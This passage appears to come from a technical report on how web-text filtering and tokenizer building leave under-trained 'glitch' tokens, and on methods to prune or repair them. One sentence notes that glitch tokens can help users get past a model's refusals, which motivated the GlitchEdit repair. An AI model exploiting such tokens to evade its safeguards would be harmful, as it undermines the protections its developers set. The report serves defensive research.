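The comparison of extractors also gave mixed results. When Li and colleagues deduplicated their combined corpus a second time, it lost 7% to 8% of its tokens. The best score fell by one point for the smaller models and rose by one point for the larger ones. Both changes may be random variation.

### What filters remove along with the junk

Trained classifiers remove much more text than simple rules do. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had a language model grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a simpler classifier to imitate the grades, and kept only pages graded 3 or higher. This left 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens. Training on the filtered text raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

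The model trained on the unfiltered FineWeb was nevertheless better at predicting tweets in African American English and posts from Reddit. The filter had also reduced the share of pages about entertainment, business and travel. It selected pages for educational value, so the pages it removed were not necessarily junk.

Filtering rules tuned on English can fail in other languages. Thai writers do not normally end sentences with a full stop, so FineWeb's punctuation rule would reject almost every Thai page. This does not affect FineWeb, which contains only English, but it would affect a multilingual corpus filtered with the same rule. If the tokenizer were trained on text that still included the Thai pages, many Thai words would have tokens but no training examples.

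Filtering probably puts rare facts at risk too. The result of a village cricket match may appear only in one table on one page, in short lines without punctuation. None of the eight benchmarks that guided FineWeb's design tests whether a model knows such facts. Even removing abusive text has a drawback, since a moderate amount of it in the training data can make a model's toxicity easier to reduce later.

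How strict a filter should be depends on what the developers measure. DCLM-BASELINE, another open corpus, keeps the 11% of pages that a classifier rates highest. When Li and colleagues kept 18% instead, the corpus grew by 68%. The model's score on a general group of tests hardly changed (47.1 compared with 47.4), but its MMLU score fell from 52.9 to 47.4. A developer who looked only at MMLU would choose the stricter filter without seeing its drawbacks elsewhere.

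### Building the tokenizer from the cleaned text

The order in which developers filter the text and build the tokenizer matters as much as the filters themselves. Suppose a username occurs 10,000 times in the raw text, 9,900 of them in counting threads that a filter removes. Judging by the counts in OpenWebText, 10,000 occurrences may have been enough for one of the later tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. If the developers build the tokenizer before filtering, the username gets its own token but appears only 100 times in the training text. If they filter first, 100 occurrences are far too few for a token, and the tokenizer splits the name into pieces that appear often in the training text.

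Land and Bartolo's comparison of GPT-NeoX and OLMo supports this order. Pythia, which like GPT-NeoX was trained on the same corpus as its tokenizer, had only 14 under-trained tokens among the 993 they tested. The models differ in other ways, but GPT-NeoX and Pythia gave similar results.

Even a small cleaning step can leave tokens untrained. Land and Bartolo found that the tokens for the tab and the carriage return appear untrained in GPT-2. Cleaning probably removed these characters from the training text, but users could still paste in a table containing tabs. Developers can avoid this mismatch by cleaning users' input the same way as the training text, or by leaving the characters in both.

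### Counting and pruning tokens

Matching the tokenizer's training text to the model's greatly reduces the number of under-trained tokens but may not eliminate them. Once the model's training text is final, developers can run the tokenizer over it and count how often each token appears. This takes a single pass through the text and far less compute than training.

They need to count the text that the model will actually read. Penedo and colleagues trained some test models on a random 350 billion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 2.3%. If a token occurs on 100 separate pages of the full corpus, the chance that such a sample contains none of them is about

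(1 − 0.023)^100 ≈ 10%

Counting the pages on which each token occurs is also useful, because a single script full of "@#&", for example, makes that token look much better trained in a raw count than it is.

Developers can then remove the unused entries before training starts. *BPE Gets Picky* (Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work by Cognetta and colleagues, who trimmed the vocabularies of translation models with little loss of quality. In some cases, however, the same text took over 13% more tokens after trimming, which makes a model slower. Removing only the entries that never occur in the training text would avoid this increase, at least on similar text.

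In an already trained model, developers could instead give an unused token a new starting vector, such as the average of the vectors for its pieces, and train the model further on text containing the token. The extra text would matter more than the new vector. GPT-J produced the same empty definition for every vector close to the centroid of its token vectors, so moving a token near the centroid would not give it a useful meaning.

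### BPE methods that discard fragments

Chizhov and colleagues changed BPE so that it removes leftovers such as " TheNitrome" while it builds the vocabulary. After each merge, their method, Picky BPE, calculates how much of each part the merge has used up:

share used = occurrences of the pair / occurrences of the part

If the share reaches a chosen threshold, the program removes the part. The small corpus from the start of this report shows the effect:

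| Part | Occurrences | Merge | Used by the merge | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "es" | 9 | "est" | 9 | 1.00 |
| "est" | 9 | "est·" | 9 | 1.00 |
| "lo" | 7 | "low" | 7 | 1.00 |
| "ne" | 6 | "new" | 6 | 1.00 |
| "new" | 6 | "newest·" | 6 | 1.00 |
| "low" | 7 | "low·" | 5 | 0.71 |
| "est·" | 9 | "newest·" | 6 | 0.67 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the program removes the first five, which are exactly the tokens that ordinary BPE left without any use. (In so small a corpus it would also remove some single letters, such as "s", which always follows "e" here. In a large corpus letters have many different neighbours.)

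A fragment may be part of several words, so the program repeats the check at every merge. It would probably have kept GPT-2's " practition" at the merge that made " practitioners" and removed it at the one that made " practitioner". A removed token can return if it becomes one of the most frequent pairs again. To split new text, the tokenizer repeats the merges and removals in their original order.

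In tests on three language pairs, translation models using Picky BPE did about as well as those using ordinary BPE, and sometimes slightly better. Many of the tokens Picky BPE removed would probably have been under-trained. The models were small, with vocabularies of at most 65,536 tokens, so the results may not carry over to a large chat model.

Picky BPE removes only fragments of longer tokens. It would drop " TheNitrome" but keep " TheNitromeFan", because the full username isn't merged into a longer token. The vocabulary stays the same size, so each removal makes room for another frequent string, which could also be a username. The method can therefore complement clean text but not replace it.

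Chizhov and colleagues describe a similar method, Scaffold-BPE, which removes a fragment when its frequency falls below that of the tokens BPE is currently adding. They argue that it compresses text less well and has no setting for how much to remove, though they are comparing it with their own method. BPE-dropout keeps the fragments but skips some merges at random during training. The model then sometimes receives "practitioners" as " practition" and "ers", so the fragment gets some training.

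### Repairs inside a trained model

A company can't easily change the vocabulary of a model it has already released, and people who use the model can't change its training text. Researchers have therefore tried to repair glitch tokens in models that are already trained.

*GlitchProber* (2024) adjusts activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. It identifies units in the later layers that are almost always active, or almost always inactive, when the model reads normal tokens. If a glitch token changes how one of these units behaves, the method pushes the unit back towards its usual value. This repaired 50.06% of glitch tokens on average, compared with 36.79% for a simpler rule that did not use the measured differences.

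GlitchEdit changes the token's embedding instead. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced it mainly as a safety measure, since glitch tokens can help a user get past a model's refusals. It mixes the faulty embedding with the embeddings of one to ten normal neighbours, trying different proportions and keeping a change only if the model's behaviour improves. This needs no training. But an under-trained token's neighbours are often unrelated to it, as with " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J, so the new embedding may be easier for the model to process without being closer to the right meaning.

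Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, add a small trainable part to some of the later layers. For a table of weights W, the repaired version is

W + λ × (a/r) × A × B

A is a narrow table with r columns, B is a narrow table with r rows, and a is a scaling factor. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million numbers, but with r set to 4, A and B together have only 32,768. The switch λ is 1 if the input contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so the model runs unchanged on inputs without one.

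Fan and colleagues report that GlitchCleaner repaired 86.88% of glitch tokens. They trained the added part on the same tokens and the same repetition request that they used to test the repair, so the result may mostly show that it memorised the answers. GlitchCleaner did less damage than retraining the whole model on the same examples. The average score on a mathematics test fell from 31.4 to 31.0 with GlitchCleaner and to 25.5 with retraining.

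### GlitchPatch: reading the string as other tokens

All the methods above need access to the model's internals. In the paper that introduced GlitchPatch, Tang and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement by changing how the tokenizer splits text. The obvious way is to delete the last merge rule for each glitch token, so that the model reads two smaller tokens instead.

Deleting the merge rules that produce glitch tokens fixed 36.82% of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 40.73% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it also broke 9.73% and 6.48% of their normal tokens. Because normal tokens are much more numerous, the Llama model lost more working tokens (about 10,300) than it gained (about 8,100). Normal tokens can break because BPE builds some of them from glitch tokens. In Qwen, for example, BPE needs the glitch token "rastructure" to build "Infrastructure". Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer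 splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, which the model handles badly.

GlitchPatch works without changing the tokenizer. After the tokenizer has run, it replaces each known glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string. "Infrastructure" remains a single token, because GlitchPatch replaces "rastructure" only where it appears as a separate token.

The difficult part is choosing the replacement. For each glitch token, the program finds the ways to spell it with normal tokens from the whole vocabulary, whether or not BPE would have used them. It then scores each candidate by how unreliable its pieces are:

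score = failures of the pieces + 0.5 × failures of neighbouring pairs + 0.02 × added tokens

The failure rates come from three short tests. Suppose one candidate spelling has two pieces, and both the pair and one of its pieces fail a third of the time. Its score is 0.33 + 0.17 + 0.02 = 0.52. Another spelling has three pieces that never fail, alone or in pairs, so it scores 0.04 and ranks higher despite being longer.

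The program tries the eight candidates with the lowest scores on the model itself. A candidate must first pass one test each of repetition, spelling and length. It then gets twelve more tests, which give its usefulness as

U = fixed/12 − 2 × broken/passed − 0.02 × added/8

Here "passed" is the number of tests the model passes with the original token, "broken" is the number of those it fails with the replacement, "fixed" is the number it fails with the original but passes with the replacement, and "added" is the number of extra tokens.

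Suppose the model passed four of the twelve tests with the original token. A two-piece spelling that fixes seven of the eight failures but causes a new one has a usefulness of about 0.58 − 0.5 = 0.08. A spelling that fixes only six and causes no new failures scores about 0.5, so the program prefers it. The best candidate must score above 0.05 and pass four final tests that weren't used to choose it. If it fails any of them, the program leaves the token unchanged.

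Over ten models, GlitchPatch fixed 85.10% of glitch tokens on average, with a range from 80.5% to 91.0%. Tang and colleagues also tested the other methods on the same models:

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken | Score on practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 0% | 0 | 45.2% |
| GlitchProber | activations | 24.63% | 382 | 46.8% |
| GlitchEdit | embeddings | 58.39% | 182 | 51.9% |
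| GlitchCleaner | added weights | 70.73% | 713 | 57.9% |
| GlitchPatch | input tokens | 85.10% | 0 | 67.8% |

GlitchPatch breaks no normal tokens because it never replaces them. The other methods also do little direct damage, since the counts of broken tokens are totals for all ten models, which together have well over a million normal tokens. The last column shows the average score on the three practical tasks described earlier, with glitch tokens in the input.

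GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner did considerably worse here than in their own papers, so GlitchPatch's lead may partly reflect the choice of models and settings. The definition of a glitch token explains less of the lead. Splitting a long token makes its letters easier to count, which could favour GlitchPatch, but it still fixes 82.24% of glitch tokens on average when they are defined only as tokens the model fails to repeat. Searching for a suitable split also matters, since splitting every glitch token in the same fixed way, even into single characters, fixed at most 54% in the three models tested.

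After the repair, the models still failed almost a third of the practical tasks. Some tokens have no other spelling, including 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, many of them single bytes or very short pieces. Developers also have to rebuild the list of replacements whenever they retrain the model. Rebuilding it took from about 20 minutes to two hours on eight graphics processors. The replacements made the models less than 0.1% slower on average.

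GlitchPatch changes only a model's input, so it would not stop a coding tool from writing a lottery slogan it had learned as a single token. GlitchPatch can also remove useful knowledge along with the fault. GPT-3 seems to have linked " gmaxwell" to Bitcoin through that one token, and might not make the connection from the pieces of the name.

For a token with a hostile tone, such as " petertodd", the repair could be meant to remove the association. But this would not help the builder with the angry customers if the tokenizer already splits his surname into several ordinary tokens, because there would be no faulty token to replace.

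### Good filters and unfair samples

Filtering the training text might not help the builder either, because filters are applied to each page separately. A complaint about him may be well written, original and free of insults, and so pass every quality test.

Filtering could even make his situation worse. Suppose his surname occurs on 40 pages. Ten of them, or 25%, are angry posts in full sentences. The other 30 are raffle results, team lists and opening hours, written in short lines without punctuation. If a filter removes 27 of these neutral pages and none of the angry posts, the posts make up 10 of the remaining 13 pages, or 77%. The model will then associate the name with fraud more strongly than it would have without the filter, even though each removal followed a reasonable rule.

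To notice this, developers would have to group the text by name and read each name's pages together. They could do this for the rare usernames that have their own tokens, because the vocabulary lists them and each appears on few pages. For an ordinary surname made of several tokens, they would first need to know which name to look for.
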